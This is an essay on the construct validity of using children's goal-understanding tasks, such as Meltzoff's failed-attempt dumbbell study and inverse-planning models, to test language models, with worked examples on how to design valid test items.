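# When do cognitive tasks designed for children validly measure goal understanding in language models?

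## Background: children's tests, language models and construct validity

Goal understanding is the ability to infer what another agent is trying to bring about, even when the attempt fails. Developmental psychologists have spent decades developing tests of this ability for infants and toddlers, who are too young to answer questions about it. Researchers now give versions of those tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether a model's score reflects the same ability as a child's score is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed long before language models existed.

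In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-old children watch an adult hold a dumbbell-shaped toy by its two ends and pull until a hand slipped off. After three failed pulls, each child was given the toy. Eight of ten children pulled it apart, though none had seen it come apart. Two of ten children who received the toy with no demonstration also pulled it apart, as did four of ten who had watched the adult merely handle it.

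Suppose we give a language model a description of the scene. A man grips a toy by its ends and pulls, but his hand slips off. He tries again, and his hand slips off again. When we ask what the man wanted, the model answers that he wanted to pull the toy apart.

The children cannot have copied the result, because nobody showed it to them. The two comparison groups also make it unlikely that the toy's shape, or the sight of an adult touching it, explains the pulling. The model's answer is also correct, but it has more possible explanations. The model may have inferred the man's goal from his actions. It may have completed a familiar pattern, since people in English prose who pull on both ends of an object usually want it to come apart. Or its training text may have included Meltzoff's experiment, along with the answer.

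### Construct validity

Psychologists call this kind of problem one of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cheerfulness and goal understanding are both constructs. Some uses of tests don't need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test may care only whether the scores predict job performance, and can check this by correlating the two. But someone who wants to measure an attribute that nobody can observe directly has nothing equivalent to compare the scores with, and has to argue from indirect evidence that the attribute accounts for them.

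In an invented example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test, X, correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs defending only when it is used as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic aspiration. If it did, an economic threat should produce a different result from a failed exam. X also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make it fairly safe to reject the aspiration explanation. Meltzoff's comparison groups similarly help rule out the possibility that the toy itself prompted children to pull, since the children who saw no demonstration should then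 have pulled as often as the rest.

Cronbach and Meehl set out to defend an interpretation of a test, and their constructs were attributes of people. This matters for task transfer, which means giving one kind of subject a test designed for another. The argument that the dumbbell test measures goal understanding rests on facts about toddlers, for example that they readily re-enact what adults do and have never encountered the toy before. Neither is true of a language model, so even if the test works well for children, its validity for a model would need a new argument.

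AI researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and they have often not argued that the scores reflect the ability in question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with high scores on established tests of reasoning and reading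 had trouble with tasks in invented languages. The paper's preferred explanation is that at least some of the established tests do not measure the abilities they are named for.

### Competence and performance

Competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates it with a student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

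Because it may seem odd to say that a machine "knows" something, Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest a more concrete version of the distinction. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, and they locate competence in those probabilities and performance in what the model writes when prompted. Researchers can check this version, at least with models whose probabilities they can inspect. But it was designed for linguistic knowledge, and it is less obvious that a high probability on the right sentence amounts to competence in reading goals,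 since a phrase can also have a high probability because it is familiar.

Competence and performance can differ, so a subject may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. The standard warning about the first error is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an official inquiry in 1904 judged the horse's abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping.

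A test can also miss an ability that is present, as happened with dogs. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test of object permanence, the capacity to keep track of things that are out of sight. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the reward, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that dogs get distracted and follow the moving container, and other measures suggest that they do have the ability. Children also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) lists misunderstanding the question, having to remember several things at once and having to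 hold back a response.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the over-generous error anthropomorphism and the opposite error "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers guard more against the first error, because they question whether a model that passes a test really has the ability but rarely ask whether a model that fails might have it too. They grant that this habit comes from a reasonable wish to restrain hype, but a test report is still biased if it offers alternative explanations only for successes.

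### How a language model differs from a child as a test subject

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a text, adjusting the values to improve the predictions. They use an enormous amount of text from the internet, including computer code. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which helps it respond suitably in conversation.

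Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a rough upper limit on the language a child hears at a million words a month. By that estimate, an 18-month-old in Meltzoff's study had heard at most about 18 million words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned from 500 billion tokens, which is more than ten thousand times as much, even allowing for tokens being shorter than words.

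Language models' training text very probably includes developmental psychology. Meltzoff built his toys in the laboratory so that no child could have played with them before. This precaution doesn't work for a model, because his article, in print since 1995, describes the toys, the failed attempts and the children's responses. More generally, Bean and colleagues point out that reusing existing test materials raises the chance that they were in a model's training data.

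A model also receives the scene in a different form. A child watches a hand slip and can then pick up the toy, but a model receives tokens. Somebody must first describe the event in words, and the wording can reveal the goal. For example, "tries to pull it apart" contains the answer, while "moves his hands outward" does not. Meltzoff devised his procedure because most tests of how children understand minds relied on verbal reports, which very young children cannot give. Presenting it to a model as text makes a test designed to work without language depend entirely on language. Many current systems also accept images, and van Duijn and colleagues call these "LLMs" too, but a picture must still be converted into a form that the network can process.

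The way a model splits text into tokens can also cause errors, and Voudouris and colleagues give arithmetic as an example. A model may process a common number such as 100 as a single token rather than as three digits, which makes long sums with unusual numbers harder than they look. Models perform much better when researchers reduce this problem. Children's arithmetic errors never have this cause, so a tester who thinks only of children would not look for it.

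Language models can also be tested repeatedly in ways that children can't. Each toddler had 20 seconds with each toy, and a toddler who has pulled the dumbbell apart once is no longer new to the task. A model without a memory feature starts every new conversation from the same point, so a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times, or change one word and ask again. This allows many more comparisons than testing children does, but researchers may mistake the number of responses for the number of subjects. In a Twitter thread in April 2023, Frank (2023) likened one response from a model to one measurement of one person. On that analogy, a thousand responses from one model resemble a thousand measurements of one person rather than tests of a thousand children, and they show how consistently that model answers that question.

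### Lean and rich interpretations

A rich interpretation attributes behaviour in a test to an understanding of goals or other mental states. On this interpretation, the toddler pulled the dumbbell apart because she understood that the adult wanted it pulled apart.

A lean interpretation explains the same behaviour by simpler processes, such as association or attention to surface features. On this reading, the model named the right goal because words about gripping and pulling often occur near "pull apart".

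Researchers can give rich or lean readings of both children's and language models' behaviour, and psychologists were arguing over how to choose between them well before anyone tested a model. At a 1997 meeting on child development, Haith objected that researchers' interpretations of infant behaviour were "much too rich" (*Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, 1998), and Spelke (1998) took the other side. *Rich or lean* (Vincini and Fantasia, 2022) shows that the argument was still unsettled 25 years later.

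### Borrowing methods from research on infants

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, the Stanford developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) observed that models do remarkable things but that nobody is sure what abstractions lie behind them. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem because infants cannot explain themselves. Researchers have had to find out from behaviour alone whether an infant has a concept of cause or of another person's mind. Frank proposed using developmental psychologists' methods to evaluate language models, alongside the standard computational ones.

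In a thread from the same spring, Frank explained more bluntly why the help was needed. People were posting a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer as proof that models could or could not reason about minds. Frank compared this to asking one stranger in the street a question about graph colouring (a problem from computer science) and concluding from the reply what humans can compute. He asked for at least dozens of test items and dozens of responses, several wordings of the task, and an explicit argument that the task measures the construct. He also asked for a control condition, a matched version of the task that changes only the thing under investigation. His example comes from research on beliefs, where researchers compare questions about a person whose belief is out of date with questions about a photograph that is out of date. Both require much the same reasoning, but only the first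 involves a mind, so a subject who handles photographs well and beliefs badly has a difficulty specific to minds.

In *Running cognitive evaluations*, Ivanova (2023) asks how to adapt test items so that a model cannot score well through "hacks", rules of thumb that bypass the skill being tested. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) converts classic developmental experiments into tests for small models trained on the kind of language that young children hear. One of its arguments for this approach is that developmental tasks often separate reasoning from other sources of difficulty, such as how a question is phrased.

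Language model researchers could also adopt psychologists' habit of challenging each other's results, and Mitchell gives an example about goals. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes only. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new displays might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal at all. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Anyone who had adapted the 2007 study for a language model,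 and scored the helper as the right answer because infants chose it, would by then have lost the evidence that infants prefer the helper.

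## What counts as inferring an intended goal

A tester who reports that a language model understands goals could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the model can name the usual outcome of a situation. A stronger claim is that it can predict which action would be efficient for someone with a given goal, and a still stronger one is that it can infer an unstated goal from an action. The tester might also mean that the model attributes an intention to the person as a mental state, or that it acts on the goal it has inferred, for example by helping. Each claim needs evidence that the weaker ones can't explain.

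### Naming the usual outcome

Suppose a person in a kitchen is holding a used paper cup, with a shelf overhead and a bin to one side. If we ask a model where the person wants to put the cup, it can answer "in the bin" without knowing anything about what the person did, because that is where used paper cups go. A correct answer shows that the model knows what people usually do with used paper cups.

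An observer can also infer a goal from an action's usual outcome. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe how an observer who has often seen an effect follow an action comes to expect that effect whenever the action occurs. They count this association as one of the ways people recognize goals, and for routine actions it is fast and usually right. But an action can have several usual effects, and association gives no way to choose among them. Running usually makes people sweat, but someone running towards a bus stop is trying to catch the bus. Association also fails when the action is new to the observer, or when the situation rules out the usual way of achieving the goal. It probably works for more actions in a language model than in an infant, since the model's training text describes far more actions than an infant has seen.

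### Predicting an efficient action

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants have another method, the "teleological stance". According to *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), one-year-olds relate an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. An observer who knows that a circle is heading for the far side of a wall can predict that it will jump over. Without the wall, the observer should expect a straight path, and infants do look longer when the circle still jumps.

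The observer can do all of this without thinking about the circle's mind. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates this with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. The teleological stance needs only the answer "To get to the other side", which explains the crossing by a future state of the world. The answer "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's mental state.

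Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that an infant who expects things to take the shortest path is already treating the movement as directed at an end point, because a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere. This is their reply to the objection that infants simply expect shortest paths. They add that infants also count fewer steps as more efficient, and do not always favour a shorter path if it means squeezing through a narrow gap. The reply is good for infants, who have to find the end point for themselves, but weaker for a model that reads "the circle wants to reach the other side", because the tester has already supplied the goal and the model only has to find a route.

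To check whether a model predicts efficient actions or just recalls usual ones, a tester can change a constraint so that the usual action is no longer efficient. Someone who wants to put a cup on a shelf usually reaches straight up. If a pane of glass covers the front of the shelf but leaves one side open, the efficient action is to reach around to that side. A model that just recalls the usual action will still predict a reach straight up.

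### Inferring a goal from an action

Inferring a goal from an action is difficult because many goals can lead to the same action. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, measure the water or have a drink, and the pouring itself may not show which. An observer has to make assumptions about which goals are likely and how people pursue them.

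Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put these assumptions into a formula. Planning starts from a goal and finds a sensible action. Inverse planning starts from the action and asks which goal would have made it sensible:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, meaning how probable the goal was before the observer saw the action. P(action | goal) is how probable it is that someone with that goal would act in this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose cheap ways of getting what they want. The probability of an action therefore falls exponentially with its cost:

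P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the action that takes the least effort. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high values the person almost never picks an action that takes more effort than necessary.

Suppose the person in the kitchen can either reach up or reach across. Reaching up costs 1 if the goal is the shelf and 3 if the goal is the bin, since the person would have to come back down. Reaching across costs 3 for the shelf and 1 for the bin. With β = 1, someone who wants the shelf reaches up with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), which is 0.88, and someone who wants the bin reaches up with probability 0.12. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person reach up raises the probability that the goal is the shelf to 0.88.

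But this is a used paper cup, so let the prior be 0.2 for the shelf and 0.8 for the bin. The shelf now gets 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, and the bin gets 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.095 (calculated with the unrounded value of 0.12). Dividing 0.176 by the total gives the shelf a probability of about 0.65, so one reach has made it the more likely goal.

Then the cup slips and falls into the bin. The intended goal is still probably the shelf. If the slip was an accident equally likely with either goal, it is no evidence about the goal, and the probability of the shelf stays at 0.65. If the person takes the cup out and reaches up again, and we treat this as a separate choice, the probability rises to 0.93. This is why repeated attempts, like the three failed pulls in Meltzoff's study, are useful.

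### Setting the goal against the outcome and the usual goal

Suppose a tester writes four versions of the kitchen scene, and the person reaches up in all of them. The cup is either a china cup, which people usually put on the shelf, or a used paper cup, which they usually put in the bin. Each kind of cup ends up on the shelf in one version and in the bin in another.

| Cup | Where it ends up | Answer from the usual goal | Answer from the outcome | Answer from the reach |
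|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf |
| China | Bin | Shelf | Bin | Shelf |
| Paper | Shelf | Bin | Shelf | Shelf |
| Paper | Bin | Bin | Bin | Shelf |

When the person fails and the china cup falls into the bin, reporting the outcome gives the wrong answer, but a model can still answer correctly by ignoring the reach and naming the place where china cups usually go. A written version of Meltzoff's dumbbell task may have the same weakness, since pulling the toy apart is also the usual goal. When the paper cup lands on the shelf, a model can answer correctly by reporting where the cup landed. Both methods give the wrong answer only when the paper cup falls into the bin. In a valid item, therefore, the intended goal must differ from both the outcome and the usual goal.

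A tester can make the intended goal too improbable. If the prior for the shelf is below about 0.12, the bin remains the more probable goal even after the person reaches up, and the tester would mark a model wrong for reasoning well and answering "the bin". Making the action more informative, for example by adding a second reach, is better than making the goal more bizarre. The tester should also include a version in which the person reaches across, because a model that still answers "the shelf" may be choosing whichever option is more surprising.

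Baker and colleagues' data show that ordinary test items can easily fail to distinguish between two explanations. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the best inverse planning model and at 0.96 with a crude rule that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards. The model and the rule made different predictions mainly on trials where the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it. This detour made sense if the dot was heading for goal A, but going through the gap would have been a quicker way to goal B. When the dot's latest steps suited A and B equally, people still rated A nearly twice as likely, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the rule predicts about equal ratings. Without those trials, there would have been little reason to prefer inverse planning to the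 rule.

Another way to check whether a model uses the action is to show it more of the action. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, along with a list of possible goals and some of the steps an agent had taken. A model that relies on its prior shouldn't improve as it sees more steps. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 44% with a tenth of the steps and 45% with all of them. The newer GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%, and GPT-OSS, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, went from 67% to 97%. The early scores are inflated, because a model was marked correct if the true goal was among those it ranked joint first, and with a tenth of the steps GPT-OSS ranked about five goals joint first on average. The improvement is better evidence,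 and suggests that the two newer models were using the steps. It doesn't show that they can separate a goal from an outcome, because the agents in these problems succeed, so a model that sees every step can work out the goal from where everything ended up.

### Attributing an intention as a mental state

A model could pass the paper cup test without representing the person as having a mind. In their 1998 paper, Csibra and Gergely divide an explanation in terms of desires into two stages. The observer first works out which future state would justify the action, then attributes a representation of that state to the agent as a desire. Baker and colleagues' formula covers only the first stage, because they assume that the agent can see everything relevant and so has no false beliefs. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely accept that this distinction limits their own research,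 because evidence that infants reason about efficiency doesn't show whether infants attribute mental states. They think adults, too, normally explain actions without appealing to mental states unless they have reason to think someone's beliefs are wrong.

The evidence for this stronger claim must come from cases where the facts alone don't explain the action, such as false belief and pretence. Suppose someone moves the bin to the other end of the kitchen while the person is out. The person comes back and reaches across to the empty spot. The reach achieves nothing, and it makes sense only if the person wants the bin and believes it is still there. Formally, the observer now needs P(action | belief, goal) and has to consider beliefs and goals together, as *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does to infer mental states.

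Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested GPT-4o on a scene of this kind. An agent looking for lunch can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. It walks on until it sees that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to eat Chinese food. The walk makes sense if the agent likes Japanese food best and didn't know that the restaurant was closed. The researchers gave the model 20 descriptions of what the agent might prefer, each with a starting probability of 5%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o assigned the right description a probability of 1.2%. Two more elaborate prompting methods made it more confident that the agent preferred Chinese food, which is what the agent ate. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o estimate how likely each action was under each description, and then applied Bayes' rule themselves,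 the right description got 48.4%. In a comparison scene where the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the same method gave that description only 0.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the pair of scenes is still a good design because the agent takes the same route and eats the same meal in both, so only what it discovers on the way can change the answer.

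Intending something also involves more than wanting it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses a 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". People who intend an outcome keep track of whether their attempts succeed, and they need not intend all the side effects they expect. A tester could therefore ask what the person will do after the cup falls, or whether someone with a sore shoulder meant to hurt it by reaching up. These questions are worth asking, but I would give them less weight than questions about false beliefs, because a model could predict that the person will retrieve the cup just by assuming that the goal hasn't changed.

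### Acting on the inferred goal

The same primer gives the example of children who open a cabinet for someone without either of them speaking. Help counts as evidence that the helper used an inferred goal only if it changes when the goal changes. If the person reached up and the cup fell into the bin, the helper should take it out and put it on the shelf. If the person reached across, the helper should leave it in the bin. Someone who returns every dropped object would help in the first case without inferring anything, and would get the second case wrong.

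Claiming that a model helps is stronger than claiming that it infers a goal, because helping also requires the model to act on what it has inferred, and models sometimes don't. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who shared something they had made and wanted either appreciation or criticism. In one small model, a simple classifier identified which the sender wanted from the model's internal activity with perfect accuracy, even for wordings it hadn't been trained on. Yet when the sender wanted appreciation, the model withheld unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Three of the six models in the main comparison had this problem. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the facts relevant to a decision more reliably than they acted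 on them. That study concerned the models' own situation rather than anyone else's goals, and most of Kwon's messages stated the sender's wish outright. Even so, both studies give reason to doubt that a model has failed to infer a goal just because it fails to help.

Helping also doesn't show that a model attributes mental states. The model could put the cup on the shelf by inferring what to do from the reach alone. A tester who wants to claim both could use the scene with the moved bin, where the helpful response is to tell the person where the bin is now.

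### Why the claim has to come before the task

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, defined a model as understanding a user's intent if it responds the same way to prompts with the same intent and differently to prompts with different intents. They then measured how much of the variation in responses came from changes in intent and how much from changes in phrasing.

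This definition deliberately leaves out whether the responses are correct. That is reasonable for its original purpose, but using the measure for the kitchen scene would be a mistake. A model that answered "the bin" whenever the person reached up, and "the shelf" whenever the person reached across, would be perfectly consistent and would respond to every change of goal, but it would get every goal wrong. To notice this problem, a tester has to know which claim the measure is meant to support.

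Choosing the claim after seeing the score also makes it too easy to fit the claim to the score. If a model passes with the china cup, a tester can call the result goal inference, although knowledge of china cups would explain it equally well. A task can also be too demanding. A model that infers goals well when everyone can see everything might still fail the scene with the moved bin because it loses track of what the person believes.

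Goal understanding requires inferring a goal from an action, even when the action fails. It doesn't require helping or attributing mental states, so a test of it can leave out helping and false beliefs. The test should use failed attempts in which the correct answer is neither the usual goal nor the actual outcome.

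## What the classic goal tasks establish about children

Psychologists infer how infants interpret another person's goals from what the infants look at, which actions they copy, when they lose patience and whether they help. Each of the classic tasks compares conditions that differ in the actor's goal and, as far as the experimenters could manage, in little else. Some of the findings are well supported, others are disputed, and one of the most famous failed to replicate in a very large study.

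### Looking time as evidence

Infants a few months old can do little except look, so researchers test them with a method called violation of expectation. The experimenter shows one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, which psychologists call habituation, and then shows two new events. If infants look longer at one of them, the experimenter concludes that it differed more from what they expected.

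*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) used typical rules for measuring looking time. A trial ended once the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row, or after 45 seconds. Habituation ended after three consecutive trials in which the infant looked no more than half as long as on the first three, or after a maximum number of trials. The experimenter who timed the looks could see the infant's face but did not know which event the infant was watching.

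An infant who looks longer at one event has noticed a difference, but the difference may have nothing to do with goals, since one event may contain more new movement. In a good experiment, infants who notice only changes in movement should look longer at one test event, while infants who follow the goal should look longer at the other.

### Reaching for one of two toys

Amanda Woodward published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1998. Infants of 6 and 9 months watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After habituation, the experimenters swapped the toys. On separate test trials, the actor reached to the old place, which now held the ball, or to the new place for the bear. Infants looked longer when she reached for the ball, even though they had already seen that arm movement many times. Nine-month-olds who had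 instead watched a rod about the size of an arm touch the bear did not show this pattern.

A hand might draw more attention to a toy than a rod does. Woodward tested this in 1999 with a purposeless movement, in which an actor let the back of her hand drop onto a toy. Infants did not single out the toy the hand landed on. In a later review, Woodward argued that neither repeated contact with an object nor attention drawn to it readily explains infants' responses to a change of goal. But infants see people grasp things every day and rarely see anyone drop the back of a hand on a toy. They could have learned that a hand tends to return to whatever it last grasped, which is a simpler explanation than that they understand what the person wants.

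The display is also ambiguous. During habituation the actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so her goal might be the toy or the place. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who picks one object over another may also be avoiding the other.

Woo and colleagues showed a version of this display to twenty 3-month-olds, who are too young to reach for things themselves. The infants looked for an average of 22.00 seconds when the actor reached for the other toy and 22.02 seconds when she reached to the other place. Some researchers had taken earlier results like this one to mean that infants don't see reaching as directed at a goal until they can reach. But when Woo and colleagues changed the habituation events, 3-month-olds did infer goals. They learned that the actor was after a toy if she had reached for it in two different places, and that she was after a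 place if she had reached there whatever was in it. Another group, who watched an actor whose movements were passive, showed no such inference.

Woo and colleagues describe younger and older infants as having different priors. A 6-month-old already expects people to reach for objects, while a 3-month-old thinks a reach is equally likely to be aimed at a place. An infant who fails Woodward's task may therefore still be able to connect actions with goals.

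Passing the task doesn't show much either. The actor always gets the toy, so her goal and the outcome are the same. Her goal is also the object she touches. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reviews findings that when an actor opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants do not.

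### A detour with nothing to go around

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a rectangle. Once the rectangle was gone, they looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across.

If infants were only comparing the test events with what they remembered, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it differed from the earlier scene in both the movement and the missing rectangle, while the jump differed only in the missing rectangle. In the control condition, other infants had first seen the circle make the same jump while the rectangle stood off to one side, where it blocked nothing. These infants did not look longer at the jump when they watched the same two test events, so an unnecessary jump surprised infants only if the circle had previously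 had a reason to jump.

Csibra and Gergely argued against the objection that infants merely expect short paths, and an experiment also bears on it. In a 2019 study described by Woo and colleagues, 3-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. In one condition, the ball changed colour and made a sound when the hand touched it. In another, the hand stopped just short and the ball lit up by itself. After the experimenters removed the barrier, infants expected a direct reach only if the earlier reaches had changed the ball. The two movements were almost identical, so a general expectation of short paths should have produced the same result in both conditions.

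Infants show less understanding of goals when they predict an action than when they react to one. In *The role of frequency information and teleological reasoning in infants' and adults' action prediction* (2011), Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues recorded where people looked before an agent moved. The agent had repeatedly taken a long path because the short one was blocked. When the short path opened, infants and adults still looked ahead to the long one, predicting from what the agent had usually done. This shows that tests of prediction and tests of surprise can give different results for the same ability. It doesn't show that infants lack the teleological stance, since adults made the same prediction and they certainly understand detours.

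### Failed attempts

In the reaching and detour tasks the actor succeeds, so the goal matches the outcome. Meltzoff's dumbbell task separates the two, which makes it the classic task most relevant to goal understanding as defined here. In his first experiment, children who saw only failed attempts completed the intended action about as often as children who saw the adult succeed.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff tested whether the movements alone would prompt children to pull the dumbbell apart. Some 18-month-olds watched a person's hands slip off its ends, and others watched a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements. Sixty percent of the children who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. If seeing something slide outwards off the ends had been enough to prompt the pulling, the device should have had a similar effect.

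This control has its own weakness. Toddlers like to copy people, and they may have ignored the device because it gave them nothing to join in with. Later work with robots suggests that young children treat some machines as having goals too. *How to Build an Intentional Android* (Itakura and colleagues, 2008) reports that toddlers re-enacted a robot's failed attempts only if the robot had made eye contact with a person. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (2024), a review, cites studies in which infants from 6.5 months identified the goals of humanoid robots.

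*Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) proposed a simpler explanation of Meltzoff's result. A failed attempt shows a child what the object can do and brings the relevant parts near each other, and the child may then discover the rest by playing. Huang and colleagues added two conditions to Meltzoff's procedure, neither of which included an adult trying and failing. One drew attention to what the objects could do, and the other placed the parts close together. In the 20 seconds allowed for a response, infants in these conditions produced about as many target acts as infants who had watched failed attempts. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, the infants who had seen the full demonstration did best. This fits poorly with Meltzoff's interpretation, because a child who has worked out the goal might be expected to go straight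 to it.

How damaging this is depends on the toy. Meltzoff used five, and three involved putting two things together: a loop over a prong, beads into a cylinder, and a square with a hole onto a post. An adult who just misses the prong leaves the loop beside it, and a toddler could then put it on without thinking about what the adult wanted. The dumbbell starts in one piece, so the position of its parts doesn't suggest pulling it apart. A child could still learn from the adult's grip that the ends are the interesting part, but the device gripped the same ends and few children pulled the dumbbell apart. The dumbbell is therefore better evidence than the set as a whole, although the comparison of person and device used only that toy.

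### Accidents and refusals

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) also separated goals from outcomes. Infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform two actions on a toy, after which something interesting happened, such as a light coming on. The adult said "There!" after an intentional action and "Woops!" after an accidental one. When the infants had their turn, they copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. The order of the two actions varied, so copying only the last action before the outcome would not have produced this result.

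The obvious simpler explanation is that infants respond to the words. They hear "whoops" when something has gone wrong and may have learned to avoid copying such actions, even if they have no idea what the adult was trying to do. Sakkalou and Gattis (2012), in *Infants infer intentions from prosody*, addressed part of this objection by using Greek words with infants who didn't know Greek. The infants still copied more of the intentional actions than the accidental ones. They therefore didn't need to understand the words, but they could still have relied on tone of voice.

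*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of short tests for children up to 47 months, includes an adapted version of the 1998 experiment. The experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button on the front and says "There!", and the lid opens to show a fish. A child passes by pressing the button and leaving the lid alone. This single item is much weaker than the original. The button is always the intended action and always comes last, so a child can pass by copying the most recent action, or by pressing the button because that is what buttons are for. The adaptation kept the procedure but lost the comparison that made it informative, even though both versions were designed for children.

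Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Unwilling Versus Unable*, measured infants' impatience when an adult failed to hand over a toy. The adult passed toys across a table to infants of 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Occasionally she was unwilling to give one, for instance holding it out and teasingly pulling it back, or unable to, for instance holding it out and dropping it so that it rolled back to her. The infant got no toy either way. From 9 months, infants reached more or turned away more when the adult was unwilling. Six-month-olds reacted about equally to both.

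Infants didn't get the toy in either case, so disappointment can't explain the difference. Using several pairs of situations also makes it less likely that one odd gesture was responsible. But an adult who teases moves and looks different from one who fumbles, and an experimenter can't remove all of those differences without also removing the evidence that the teasing adult is unwilling. Infants might have learned that fumbling adults usually hand over the toy in the end, while teasing adults make them wait. The result shows that 9-month-olds distinguish two reasons for the same failure, but it is less certain whether they represent those reasons as intentions.

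### Switching on a lamp with the head

In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp with her forehead. In one group, the adult said she was cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands, while in the other her hands lay free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own heads to switch on the lamp, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

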